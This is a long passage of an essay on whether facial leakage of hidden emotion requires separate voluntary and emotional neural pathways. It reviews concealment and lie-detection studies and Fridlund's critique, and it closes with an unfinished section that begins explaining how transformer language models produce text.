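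The argument for leakage still holds, because it needs only partly separate pathways. But the recordings change where the effort to hide a feeling might act. In the older account, voluntary control has to stop an emotional command that arrives in the brainstem from elsewhere. If the motor cortex and the cingulate area exchange signals throughout a gesture, voluntary control could act on the cingulate area before any command leaves the cortex, and the early activity suggests there is time for this. Signals sent directly from the amygdala to the relay cells would bypass this control, and someone hiding a feeling would have to counter them lower down or with other muscles.

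## Experiments on people hiding or faking emotion

The stroke patients and, as far as anyone can tell, the macaques were not hiding emotions. Psychologists test how much of a hidden emotion shows on a healthy face by arousing an emotion in volunteers, asking them to conceal it or show a different one, and filming their faces. They have also studied films of people who were lying for their own reasons, including some who had killed the relative they were asking the public to find.

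### Faking an expression in the laboratory

Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke published one such experiment in 2008, in *Reading Between the Lies*. Participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy or neutral images. They had to show what they felt, simulate an emotion they did not feel, mask a real emotion with a different expression, or neutralize it by keeping a blank face. A camera recorded 30 frames a second, and coders examined all 104,550 frames of the 697 expressions.

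Every participant showed, at least once, an emotion that did not match the expression they were supposed to be making. Mismatches were more common when people masked an emotion than when they expressed a real one, and negative emotions were harder to fake than happiness.

The figure of 100 percent depends on how many chances each person had to slip, so it doesn't prove that nobody can hide a feeling. The published totals are consistent with 41 participants making 17 expressions each. Someone who slipped in one expression out of four on average would have a better than 99 percent chance of slipping at least once in 17. The share of masked expressions that contained a slip would be a better measure of how hard it is to hide a feeling.

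The coders counted any emotion other than the intended one as a mismatch, so not every mismatch is leakage. If a participant covers sadness with a smile, sadness in the brow is leakage but surprise is not. Coders also found mismatches when participants were showing what they really felt and so had nothing to leak. Mixed feelings, stray movements and coding errors probably account for some of these, and presumably for some of the mismatches in masked expressions too. Only the extra mismatches in masked expressions, beyond the rate for genuine ones, are therefore good evidence of leakage.

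Porter, ten Brinke and colleagues (2011), in *Would I lie to you?*, used the same method with 100 students. Coding their 2,437 expressions took three years. Two coders agreed on whether an expression contained a mismatch in 87 percent of cases, or 0.68 after correction for chance. The coders did not know which expressions were genuine, but they knew which emotion the student was trying to show, and this may have influenced how they read ambiguous frames.

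The students also filled in questionnaires about psychopathic traits and emotional intelligence. Those who described themselves as more manipulative showed shorter mismatches when they faked an emotion (the correlation was −0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation between students). They also showed shorter mismatches when they expressed real emotions, and there the correlation was stronger, at −0.35. Porter and colleagues had predicted that such people would leak less because they feel less. This explanation fits both results, while skill at hiding feelings could explain only the first.

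Emotionally intelligent students kept up a faked emotion for longer but were no better at concealing a real one. So the ability to fake an expression may be partly separate from the ability to conceal one, although the correlations were weak (below 0.2) and the researchers tested many of them.

The laboratory then compared mild and strong versions of the images. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) reported that leakage was more likely and lasted longer when people masked an intense emotion than when they masked a weak one. When people tried to keep a blank face, strong emotion was more likely to show in the upper face. Leakage was greatest in fearful expressions and least in happy ones, perhaps because people practise smiling every day but seldom have reason to fake fear.

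### Holding one part of the face still

In *Executing Facial Control During Deception Situations* (2011), Carolyn Hurley and Mark Frank had participants try to suppress a particular movement, such as smiling or raising the eyebrows, while an interrogator questioned them. HealthDay (2011) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to lie or tell the truth about taking a pair of movie tickets from an envelope.

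The participants moved less but could not stop moving completely. *Darwin the Detective* (ten Brinke, Porter and Baker, 2011) reports that they failed to suppress raised eyebrows more often than smiles. This agrees with the view that people control the upper face less well than the lower face. But people also raise their eyebrows to emphasize words, often without noticing, and an interrogation is mostly talking. Participants may have failed to stop the movement because they did not know they were making it. An eyebrow raised in mid-sentence also reveals nothing about the tickets, so the experiment measured control over movement, not leakage of emotion.

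When participants tried to suppress one movement, the rest of the face moved less too. They may have decided that keeping still was safest, or it may be hard to restrain one group of muscles without restraining the others. Ekman and Friesen had warned that a suddenly blank face is suspicious, so a liar who keeps the eyebrows down may still give off a deception clue by looking stiff.

### Appeals by people who had killed a relative

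Laboratory volunteers lose little if someone detects their deception, so Ten Brinke and Porter looked for liars with a lot at stake in news footage from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They collected 78 televised appeals in which people asked for help in finding a missing relative or a relative's killer. Courts later convicted 35 of the speakers of involvement in the relative's death, on evidence such as the victim's blood, security footage or a confession. The other 43 were telling the truth, and in most of those cases a court had convicted someone else.

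Coders who did not know who was lying examined 74,731 frames, judging the upper and lower halves of the face separately. Over the whole appeal, 40 percent of the liars showed disgust in the lower face, against 16 percent of the truthful relatives. The truthful relatives more often showed sadness, both in the upper face (56 percent against 31) and in the lower face (49 percent against 20). Even so, almost half of the truthful relatives did not show sadness around the eyes and brow.

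In 52 of the films, the speaker appealed directly to the missing person, a supposed kidnapper or the public. A liar making such an appeal has to ask for something he knows is impossible. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker later coded the movements of individual facial muscles in 52 direct appeals, apparently the same ones. The first three rows of the table come from their paper, and the others from ten Brinke and Porter.

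| Sign during the direct appeal | Liars showing it (of 26) | Truthful relatives showing it (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole eyebrow raised | 14 | 4 |
| Corners of the mouth pulled up | 15 | 5 |
| Corners of the mouth pulled down | 13 | 22 |
| Surprise in the upper face | 15 | 5 |
| Happiness in the lower face | 13 | 6 |
| Sadness in the upper face | 6 | 11 |
| Sadness in the lower face | 4 | 10 |
| Micro-expression in the upper face only | 2 | 3 |
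| Micro-expression in the lower face only | 4 | 5 |
| Micro-expression across the full face | 0 | 2 |

Much of the difference between the liars and the truthful relatives came from bad acting. Grief raises the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. People who try tend to raise the whole eyebrow and look surprised. A viewer who notices this may suspect that the speaker's sadness is false but learns nothing about what the speaker feels instead. In Ekman and Friesen's terms, the raised eyebrow is therefore a deception clue, not leakage.

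The liars' smiles are more likely to be leakage, but the two papers explain them differently. Ten Brinke and Porter regard them as leaked happiness, which might come from satisfaction at the death or from nervous laughter. Ten Brinke and colleagues point out that the muscle around the eyes stayed relaxed, and conclude that the liars smiled to cover another feeling, possibly disgust. A two-pathway account would attribute an involuntary smile of happiness to the emotional pathway and a deliberate smile that covers another feeling to the voluntary one.

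The truthful relatives spoke for about 20 seconds on average and the liars for about 10, so the truthful relatives had twice as long to make any given movement. This may explain why more of them pulled down the corners of the mouth. When ten Brinke and colleagues compared the share of the appeal that this movement occupied, the difference (28 percent against 18) was not statistically significant. The liars raised their eyebrows and smiled more often despite having half the time, so those results are more secure.

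A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in their relationship to the missing person. Twenty of the 35 liars were talking about a spouse or partner, compared with one of the 43 truthful speakers, most of whom were looking for a child or parent. A higher proportion of the liars were also men. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore reflect how husbands and parents differ when they speak in public about a missing relative. Truthful husbands whose wives were missing would be a better comparison group, if researchers could find enough of them.

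After the 2008 experiment, Porter's university, Dalhousie, publicized a strong version of Darwin's idea. According to *Where the truth lies* (2008), some facial muscles will not contract without genuine emotion, and Porter said that a lie told to avoid life imprisonment "will be revealed anyway". The appeals are a fair test of both statements. Half the liars pulled down the corners of the mouth, a movement Darwin associated with grief, and the liars raised the inner eyebrow alone about as much as the truthful relatives did. One killer, Michael White, convinced even his victim's mother.

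### How rare micro-expressions are

*Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* credits micro-expressions with a vital role in defence, suicide intervention and criminal investigation. It gives their duration as 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, which is one to six frames of the films in these experiments.

In the 2008 experiment, nine of the 41 participants (22 percent) produced at least one micro-expression. Micro-expressions occurred in about 14 of the 697 expressions (2 percent), and none involved the whole face. When the laboratory varied the strength of the emotion, a quarter of the participants showed a partial micro-expression, and again nobody showed the complete kind that Ekman and Friesen had described.

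In the direct appeals, only two people showed complete micro-expressions. Both were truthful relatives, and they showed five brief flashes of sadness between them, perhaps because they were holding back tears to finish speaking. Partial micro-expressions were about as common among liars as among truthful relatives. An investigator who treated a flash of emotion as a sign of guilt would have suspected slightly more innocent people than killers.

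In contrast, researchers in one experiment interviewed volunteers before a mock crime and found that brief negative expressions distinguished those who were lying about their intentions from those who were not. The difference appeared when the researchers counted expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, at least twice the usual limit. Ordinary expressions commonly last half a second, so this result gives little support to the idea that the very shortest expressions are special.

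Most of the leakage in these studies lasted longer than a micro-expression and appeared in only part of the face, like a smirk below a mournful brow. Ekman and Friesen's micro-expression suggests that a person showed an emotion fully and then suppressed it. A partial expression that lasts a second or more looks more like an emotion that the person is suppressing the whole time, but not completely.

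### Smiles and the muscle around the eyes

In a Duchenne smile, the corners of the mouth rise and the muscle that circles the eye contracts, raising the cheeks and sometimes wrinkling the outer corners of the eyes. It is named after Duchenne de Boulogne, a nineteenth-century French neurophysiologist who studied the facial muscles by stimulating them electrically. Psychologists came to treat this contraction of the eye muscle as a marker of real enjoyment, on the theory that few people can produce it correctly at will. Duenwald (2005), in *The Physiology of . . . Facial Expressions*, wrote that no more than one person in ten has the necessary voluntary control.

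The best-known experiment on the marker used student nurses, who had good reason to hide their feelings because they expected to need to do so at work. *Face, voice, and body in detecting deceit* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 1991) describes 31 of them. Each nurse first watched a pleasant film and honestly described her feelings to an interviewer who could not see the screen. Later she watched a film of amputations and burns while trying to convince the interviewer that it was also pleasant. The nurses did not know they were being filmed until the experiment was over.

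The researchers counted Duchenne smiles and masking smiles, defining the latter as smiles with visible traces of a negative emotion. Duchenne smiles averaged 2.49 in the honest interviews and 1.62 in the deceptive ones, while masking smiles averaged 0.71 and 1.14. Both differences were statistically significant. The masking smiles are closer to leakage in the strict sense than anything in the televised appeals, because the hidden emotion was visible. Ten Brinke and colleagues use "masking smile" more loosely, for any smile without the eye muscle. Such a smile may just be polite. Ekman and colleagues (1988) counted 17 further types of smile, almost half of them conversational signals, such as the smile a listener gives to show that he is following.

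The nurses' ratings of their own feelings give some reason to doubt the Duchenne marker. After the amputation film they rated their pleasant feelings at an average of 1.13 on a nine-point scale, which is close to none, yet their average for Duchenne smiles was still about two thirds of their average for the pleasant film. Some of these smiles may have been real, since the interview went on for two or three minutes after the film ended and a nurse might have enjoyed the conversation or felt relieved. But some nurses were probably contracting the eye muscle without enjoyment.

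Later experiments found that many people can produce a Duchenne smile on request. A broad grin also pushes the cheeks up, so someone who poses a big enough smile may appear to be enjoying himself without thinking about his eyes. Patterson, Crivelli and Fridlund (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, cite the supposed authenticity of Duchenne smiles as pseudoscience that has survived the evidence against it. Fridlund, who also questioned the staged meetings in the macaque experiments, has long argued that faces serve social purposes more than they express feelings. His position is harsher than the nurses' results require. Duchenne smiles were more common when the nurses were enjoying themselves, so they are weak evidence of enjoyment, though a single smile doesn't prove it.

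The other supposed difference between posed and spontaneous smiles is timing, as posed smiles tend to begin more abruptly. But posed smiles are also often larger, especially when an experimenter has just asked for one, and larger movements are usually faster. Researchers therefore need to compare smiles of the same size.

The physical differences between posed and spontaneous expressions, whatever they are, affect how observers perceive emotion. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, by Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, questions the common practice of testing emotion recognition with photographs or films of posed faces. If observers read the two kinds of face differently, such tests may be a poor guide to how well people notice emotion in everyday life, including emotion that someone is trying to hide.

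### How reliably the cues reveal a lie

Untrained observers did little or no better than chance in all of Porter's laboratory experiments. According to *Hiding and Detecting Deception*, an older review, police officers and others who detect lies for a living usually perform at about chance too, but they tend to suspect people, whereas students tend to believe them. Both groups are confident in their judgements.

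People who measure faces detect lies better than people who only watch them. Ekman and colleagues combined the two kinds of smile with the pitch of the voice, which rose slightly when the nurses lied. They classified 19 nurses correctly and 3 wrongly, and could not classify the other 9. They reported 86 percent accuracy, which leaves out the unclassified nurses; counting all 31, the figure is about 61 percent. Ten Brinke and Porter combined two facial signs with the number of words and the share of tentative words such as "maybe", and classified 90 percent of the direct appeals correctly.

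Both results probably exaggerate how well the cues would work on new people. Ekman and colleagues based their predictions partly on earlier analyses of the same nurses, and ten Brinke and Porter tested their formula on the same 52 appeals they had fitted it to. Ten Brinke and Porter also report that a day's training raised a group of psychologists from 46 to 81 percent accuracy, but the psychologists were taught cues found in these appeals and then tested on the same appeals.

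Even a real cue can mislead when liars are uncommon. Suppose that 1,000 people make televised appeals and 100 of them are killers. At the rates in the table, about 58 of the killers and 173 of the 900 innocent relatives would smile during the direct appeal, so three quarters of the people who smiled would be innocent. Ekman and colleagues warned against using their measures to identify liars, and recommended that interrogators treat a change in the face or voice only as a reason to ask more questions.

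Most lies give fewer visible clues than these. A 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that many behaviours people associate with lying are only weakly linked to it, or not linked at all. Ten Brinke and colleagues agree that everyday lies probably produce few or no visible signs, and they expect leakage mainly when the liar is hiding a strong emotion or has a lot at stake. Patterson and colleagues go further, listing the belief in dependable clues to deception as one of the four misconceptions they describe. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues, in *Veracity judgement, not accuracy*, call the research on the diagnostic value of emotional cues mixed, which seems fair.

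Emotion may leak often even if cues to deception are weak. Someone who lies without feeling much has little emotion to leak. People can also leak fear for reasons unrelated to lying. An innocent suspect may be terrified that the police won't believe him, and an observer who correctly sees his fear would be wrong to conclude that he is guilty.

The face may not be the best place to look for leakage. *Hiding and Detecting Deception* cites a 1985 review in which the body and tone of voice were more revealing than the face. In an early experiment by Ekman and Friesen, deceivers said they had tried harder to disguise their faces than their bodies. People may leak less from the face because they guard it more closely, which would help explain why Ekman and Friesen thought the face so well equipped for lying.

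### Which pathway moved the muscles

The argument that two pathways cause leakage depends on the claim that people cannot fully block emotional facial movements at will. These experiments are good evidence for that claim, at least when the emotion is strong. Participants repeatedly failed to control their faces, and they failed more when the emotion was stronger.

The films show which muscles moved and when, but not which part of the brain sent the command. Every command reaches the muscles through the facial nucleus, so a coder can't tell whether a smile began in the motor cortex, the cingulate cortex or the amygdala. Ten Brinke and colleagues tried to infer the source from the part of the face that moved, expecting liars to lose control of the upper face first because it is under less voluntary control. But the liars' smiles, a lower-face movement, distinguished them from truthful relatives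 about as well as their raised eyebrows did. The raised eyebrows were also probably posed, which would make them evidence of failure to imitate grief rather than failure to hide emotion.

Differences in timing or in the choice of muscles do not show that posed and spontaneous expressions use separate pathways either. A person's natural signature is quicker and smoother than the same signature copied slowly from paper, although the same nerves drive the hand both times. A posed smile could also differ from a spontaneous one without a separate pathway, because the person is attending to it, has practised it less, or began it at a different moment. Ten Brinke and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to overstretched attention, since a liar must keep up a story while controlling their face, and attention can run short with either one pathway or two.

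None of these experiments included the patients with facial paresis described earlier, and running them on those patients could bring researchers closer to an answer. If the voluntary pathway holds emotion back, as Miele and colleagues believe, a patient with volitional facial paresis who tries to hide amusement should leak more on the weak side of the face than on the healthy side. A patient with emotional facial paresis should leak less on the weak side, because less emotional drive reaches it. Healthy people don't have this contrast between the two sides of the face.

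## Whether leakage requires two pathways

Films of people hiding their feelings show that emotion often leaks out, but not which pathway carried it. One way to test whether leakage depends on two pathways is to ask whether people leak emotion through parts of the body where nobody invokes two pathways, and whether a face with a single pathway could leak in the same way. Ekman and Friesen's original explanation is a good place to start, because it hardly relies on two pathways.

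### How attention explains leakage

Ekman and Friesen began by comparing what the face, the hands and the feet can convey, based on how quickly each moves, how many distinguishable patterns it can make and how easily other people can see it. The face does best on all three measures, and the feet and legs do worst. Feet move slowly, can do little while a person is standing, and are hidden by shoes and a table in most conversations.

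People respond more to a companion's face than to their legs, and hands fall in between. Someone who frowns may be asked what is wrong, but hardly anyone remarks on tense calves. People watch hands that gesture in the air but look away when a hand goes to a nose or an ear. Ekman and Friesen noticed that drivers groom themselves behind clear glass as if they were in a bathroom, and that an onlooker caught watching is the one who feels embarrassed.

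These reactions teach people which parts of their bodies to monitor. People are most aware of what their faces are doing and least aware of their feet, and facial movements are the easiest for them to repeat on purpose. They also hold one another responsible for their facial expressions and have more words for them than for anything feet do.

Leakage follows from these habits. Liars don't try to control parts of the body that others ignore, and they can't restrain movements they haven't noticed. A liar may smile while tearing at a fingernail, or talk calmly while his foot kicks. Ekman and Friesen thought that many such movements were fragments of actions learned early in life, such as scratching, soothing oneself or fending someone off, which people later repeat out of habit. *The effect of lying upon foot and leg movement* gives the same reason for watching the feet, which are mostly out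 of sight and get little attention.

Ekman and Friesen mentioned something like a second pathway only for the face. They gave several reasons why people watch their faces so carefully, and one was that people may have to, because the facial muscles move fast and respond to involuntary as well as voluntary events.

Ekman and Friesen's explanation predicts that leakage shrinks when people pay attention to it. They wrote that readers who believed their paper should find it fairly easy to stop leaking through their hands and feet. They also thought that actors and dancers leak little, because directors and audiences keep telling them how their movements look. They did not measure actors' leakage, but if actors do leak less than other people, the number of pathways cannot be the reason, because actors have the same pathways as everyone else.

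### Heads and bodies in silent films

Ekman and Friesen tried out their explanation on films of 120 short interviews with 40 women in psychiatric hospitals. They could be confident that the patient was deceiving someone, and say what she was hiding, in only three interviews. They showed these three films without sound to people who did not know that the women were patients. One group saw only the head and the other saw only the body from the neck down. Both groups chose adjectives from a long list to describe each woman.

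One woman, who had entered hospital with hallucinations and delusions, was explaining her illness away nine days later, although she was still anxious and confused. Ekman and Friesen thought she was deceiving herself. Of the 27 people who saw only her head, 70 percent chose "cheerful", compared with 11 percent of the 28 who saw only her body. For "tense", the figures were 18 and 68 percent.

The result was less clear for a depressed woman who was pretending to feel better. People who saw her body were more likely to call her tense (82 percent versus 44 percent), but nearly everyone in both groups called her anxious. Ekman and Friesen attributed this to the end of the film, where she gave up pretending and cried.

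Bodies may look tenser than faces even when nobody is hiding anything, so these comparisons need films of the same women being honest. Ekman and Friesen had one partial check of this kind. Shortly before the depressed woman left hospital, she had become overexcited and was flirting girlishly, apparently without realizing it. People who saw only her legs and feet guessed that she was in her teens, while those who saw her face guessed that she was in her thirties. Films from the day she was admitted produced no such difference, so her feet did not always make her look younger. But this is one woman, and they acknowledged that they had not shown which movements gave observers their impressions.

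Ekman and Friesen reported in 1974 that the body can reveal a lie more than the face can. *Detecting Deceptive Communication From Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues*, a dissertation, replicated their finding when people lied about their feelings but not when they lied about a factual event. This difference makes sense if the body was leaking emotion, since someone who lies about a fact may not feel much.

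### Four ways a feeling can escape

A hidden feeling could reach the face in at least four ways.

- **A separate emotional pathway.** The emotional command travels by a route that voluntary commands cannot block. The signals that the amygdala sends through relay cells in the brainstem are the best candidate.
- **A late command.** The face starts to move before the person tries to stop it.
- **A weak command.** The person tries to stop the movement in time, but the emotion is too strong.
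- **A failure to monitor.** The person does not notice the movement and so does not try to stop it.

Only the separate pathway requires a split. The other three could happen in a brain with one pathway or two.

Ekman and Friesen described late commands when they wrote that a facial expression may begin to emerge before people are fully aware of it and can suppress it. They expected people deceiving others to notice their expressions and interrupt them partway through, and people deceiving themselves to show complete but very brief expressions. The second prediction is harder to explain, because if people do not notice an expression, something other than deliberate effort must end it so quickly. Ekman and Friesen did not say what.

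In their example, a person trying to keep a neutral face cannot hold back laughter, and a trace of the smile remains at the corners of the lips. This is a case of a weak command. The concealment experiments also suggest weak commands, since strong emotions leaked more than mild ones.

Failures to monitor may happen because attention is limited, since someone who is busy monitoring his own face has less attention left for his hands. *Hiding and Detecting Deception* describes a different, "hydraulic" idea, in which controlling one part of the body leads to more activity in another, as if a feeling were a fluid under pressure. Hurley and Frank's volunteers moved the rest of the face less when they suppressed one movement, which does not fit the hydraulic idea, at least within the face.

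The chapter also summarizes two experiments on how much liars cared about succeeding. When the stakes were high, such as when a panel of their peers was monitoring them, the liars' nonverbal behaviour gave them away more than their words did. Their words were more revealing when the lie was part of a "little" game. The motivated liars also moved more stiffly, so trying harder may reduce the leakage of emotion but replace it with stiffness, which is a deception clue.

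Ekman's later theory of facial expression also leaves the number of pathways open. It relies on display rules, learned rules about when to show an emotion and when to hide it. Crivelli and Fridlund explain in *Inside-Out* that, in this theory, the rules alter the signal to the facial muscles before they contract. That requires an emotional command and something that modifies it, but the modifying signal could come from the same network as the command or arrive by a separate route.

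### A worked example

Suppose a mourner at a funeral remembers something funny. The numbers in this example are invented. Her amusement sends 10 units of drive to the muscles that lift the corners of her mouth. Two hundred milliseconds later, she starts to suppress the smile with a command of 8 units. Other people can see any movement above 1 unit.

For the first 200 milliseconds, her muscles receive 10 units and she smiles openly. After that they receive 10 − 8 = 2 units, which is still above the threshold, so a faint smile remains.

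If her brain has two pathways, the 10 units travel down one and the suppressing command travels down the other. They meet at the facial nucleus, which passes on 10 units at first and then 2. If her brain has a single pathway, the two signals meet in the cortex, and the difference between them travels down to the nucleus, which again passes on 10 units and then 2. A film of her face would look the same in both cases.

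| Suppressing command | When it starts | Drive in the first 200 ms | Drive afterwards | What other people can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 200 ms late | 10 | 2 | An open smile, then a faint one |
| 10 units | 200 ms late | 10 | 0 | A flash of a smile |
| 8 units | At once | 2 | 2 | A faint smile throughout |
| 9.5 units | At once | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 10 units | At once | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
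| None, because she does not notice | Never | 10 | 10 | An open smile |

Every row is the same whether her brain has one pathway or two. When suppression is complete and immediate, nothing leaks even with two pathways, because 10 opposing units at the nucleus cancel the 10 units from the emotional pathway.

Real signals probably do not add and subtract this neatly, and a muscle can contract only so far. But another way of combining the signals would give the same result, as long as it was the same in both brains. If one pathway is faster than the other, the 200 milliseconds already includes that difference, because it is the gap between the signals when they reach the muscles.

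In the table, a strong command that starts late produces a flash, and a weak command that starts early produces a faint expression that lasts. Most of the leakage in the concealment experiments looked like the faint expression. However, the participants knew they would have to control their faces, so they may have started suppressing before an image appeared. People surprised by an emotion in everyday life may produce more flashes.

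### Testing each claim

One of the four claims in the argument from two pathways to leakage is that posed and spontaneous movements use partly separate pathways. Evidence from patients with strokes in the pons supports this claim well, although recordings from monkeys suggest that the cortical areas work together.

The claim that the will cannot fully block emotional movements also has good support, from healthy people who failed to keep a blank face and from C.B., who could not stop laughing. But this evidence is consistent with the face having a single pathway.

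Incomplete suppression lets emotional movement escape only when the remaining movement is strong enough to see. If the mourner suppresses 9.5 of her 10 units, the remaining 0.5 is too weak for anyone to see a smile.

Emotion can leak without separate voluntary and emotional pathways. In the example, a brain with one pathway leaks emotion whenever its command to suppress an expression is late, weak or missing. Hands and feet also leak emotion, and explanations of that leakage do not involve two pathways.

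The hands and feet may have an emotional pathway as well, since Holstege's emotional motor system controls more than the face, and a frightened cat defends itself with its whole body. Such a pathway might explain a kicking foot, but it explains learned actions less well. Ekman and Friesen give the example of a person who snaps a pencil because he is holding back anger, and it is hard to believe that people have an emotional pathway for that action.

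Slips of the tongue are an even clearer case. Ekman and Friesen mention them as a form of verbal leakage that interested Freud. Suppose a man hiding an affair calls his wife by his lover's name. The wrong name presumably reaches his mouth by the same route as the right one. Patients with Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome lose their speech but can still laugh, which suggests that ordinary words depend on the voluntary pathway. His secret therefore leaks through the pathway he is supposed to control.

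Having two pathways does not guarantee leakage either. In the example, complete and immediate suppression prevents it in both brains. Such suppression seems to be rare in people who feel a strong emotion, but its rarity does not follow from their having two pathways.

Most leakage from the human face might still come from emotional signals that voluntary commands cannot reach, even if other kinds of leakage are possible. None of the concealment experiments tested this. Leakage alone is not evidence that the face has two pathways, since a face with one pathway would also leak.

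### What a second pathway would add

If emotion has its own pathway, some muscles might receive emotional commands but too few voluntary ones to stop them. People would then leak emotion through those muscles however hard they tried to hide it.

Researchers could look for muscles that people cannot control voluntarily by giving people different kinds of help. People who leak because they do not notice their faces should improve when they watch themselves on video. People who start too late should improve if someone warns them that a funny or disgusting image is coming. People whose commands are too weak should improve if they use other muscles, for example by biting the lip. If none of these helps with a particular muscle, that muscle may be beyond voluntary control.

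Few facial muscles seem to be completely beyond voluntary control, and many people can even pose a Duchenne smile. But someone who can contract a muscle on request may still be unable to keep it still during a laugh, and the two abilities may depend on different fibres.

Even a complete lack of control would not prove that there are two pathways to the same muscles. People cannot decide whether to blush, so a blush can reveal embarrassment they want to hide. The blood vessels in the cheeks respond to an involuntary system, and people have no direct voluntary pathway to them.

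Only the loss of one kind of movement while the other survives in the same muscles, as in the Aachen patient, points clearly to separate routes. Late, weak or missing commands cannot explain his case, because he was not trying to hide anything. The best evidence for two pathways therefore comes from patients rather than from the leakage that the pathways are supposed to explain.

### Fridlund's objection

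Alan Fridlund, who questioned the idea that a Duchenne smile is a sign of real enjoyment, rejects the assumption made so far that a leaked expression comes from an emotion inside the person. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015), he argues that people use their faces to influence others. They smile to invite someone to play or make friends, scowl to warn someone to back off, and make a sad face to ask for help. They can make any of these faces without feeling the matching emotion.

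On this view, what looks like a hidden feeling leaking onto the face is a brief conflict between two intentions. A guest who wants to leave a party but also wants to please the host may start to turn away and then smile. Crivelli and Fridlund compare micro-expressions to the half-finished movements that many animals make when torn between two actions, and say they have seen no evidence that micro-expressions reliably show a suppressed emotion.

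Much of the evidence for this view comes from studies of when people smile. Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, cite a study of bowlers who smiled when they turned to face their friends and not when they made a strike. In a study of judo fighters, only about 20 percent of the winners of medal matches smiled in the way theories of emotion predict, and those who smiled at the end of the match were interacting with the audience. In another experiment, people left a laboratory and found a bright green room where there had been a plain corridor. They looked more surprised if they were with a friend than if alone or with a stranger, but they did not report feeling more surprised.

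These studies show that an audience affects how much people express on their faces, but they do not rule out an effect of emotion, because a bowler who turns to his friends may smile more after a strike than after a miss.

Fridlund's 2015 essay argues that evolution favours facial displays that help people deal with others, whatever the brain does to produce them. Separate routes to the face would therefore not show that one carries true feelings and the other carries social signals. The essay does not discuss patients with facial paresis, but the bedside test used on them does not show this either. The doctor tells a joke and watches the patient smile, so the smile that the test treats as emotional is also a response to another person. Patients with emotional facial paresis may have lost the smiles that people give each other without thinking about it.

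This reading fits the patients fairly well, and it would keep the two pathways but rename them. It fits C.B. less well, because his unwanted laughter did not seem to serve any social purpose. But he was not amused either, so his case also fits poorly with the view that laughter expresses amusement.

### Replies to Fridlund

Ekman and his colleagues replied that people make facial expressions when they are alone, so expressions cannot be only social signals. Fridlund answered that people who are alone still have others in mind. He and his colleagues found that how much people smiled when alone depended on whether they believed a friend was taking part in the experiment elsewhere.

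Ekman and a colleague then said that such studies should not count unless they separated Duchenne smiles from other smiles. Fridlund pointed out that all the smiles had occurred in private, where smiles were genuine according to Ekman's theory. In 1997 Ekman accepted that some people may follow display rules even when alone.

That concession matters for research on hidden emotion because researchers need to know what a face would have looked like if the person were hiding nothing, and they used to assume that a solitary face showed this. The best-known evidence came from Friesen's 1972 experiment, in which American and Japanese students watched unpleasant films. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, Ekman repeatedly described it as a comparison between watching alone and watching with an experimenter, in which the Japanese students covered their negative expressions with smiles only when the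 experimenter was present.

The experiment actually had three parts. The students watched the film alone, then with the experimenter, and then while the experimenter interviewed them during a replay. The two groups' faces differed only in the interview. Ekman replied in 2017 that the groups' similarity in the second part was further evidence that expressions are universal. Crivelli and Fridlund answer that the theory had predicted a difference there, but none appeared. The Japanese students may still have been hiding their feelings in the interview, but they were also dividing their attention between the questions and the film.

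Crivelli and Fridlund also object that nobody can detect an expression before it reaches the face. If so, researchers cannot tell a hidden expression from one that never started. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2019, because the recordings from monkeys have since shown that cortical activity can indicate which gesture is coming before the face moves. In principle, researchers could use the same method to look for a threat that a monkey prepared but held back, although the studies so far did not do this.

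Another reply is that participants in the concealment experiments leaked more with strong images than with mild ones, even though their instructions were the same, so the social situation cannot explain the difference. Fridlund could say that a strongly disgusting image makes people want more strongly to turn away, and that this competes with their wish to look pleased. But the wish to turn away from something disgusting is very close to what most people mean by disgust, so the disagreement would be mostly about words.

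The two sides also disagree about what an observer learns from a face. Fridlund argues that customers who meet a car salesman with a winning smile should care less about whether he is happy than about whether he will treat them fairly. His point is reasonable, and it also applies to leaked expressions. Crivelli and Fridlund report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea regard a gasping face, which many psychologists treat as the expression of fear, as a threat. A Trobriander who saw someone leak this expression might conclude that the person was hostile, while a European would conclude that the person was afraid.

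None of this rules out leakage, because Ekman and Friesen's definition covers plans as well as emotions. Suppose a manager is warmly reassuring an employee she has decided to dismiss, and for a moment her face shows rejection. Fridlund would say that two intentions were in conflict, but the manager was trying to hide one of them, and an employee who reads the manager's face correctly learns of it. This counts as leakage, and it can happen in a brain with a single pathway to the face if the manager is slow to suppress the movement or fails to notice it.

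## What two pathways would mean in a language model

The claim that leakage requires two pathways could be tested on a system with a single route to its output. Language models are convenient candidates because researchers can record every number inside one, change any of them and run the same text again, which they can't do with a person's brain. But a model has no nerves, so researchers first have to decide what would count as a pathway.

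### How a language model produces text

A language model continues a piece of text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The three models in Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which are small by current standards, use lists of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

Each list then goes through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in Shi's models. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Each component takes the current list as input and adds its own numbers to it. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the list therefore keeps its information while each layer refines it, although a later component can cancel an earlier addition by adding its negative. Researchers call this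 running total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model compares the running state of the latest token with a separate list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the model draws the next token from these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

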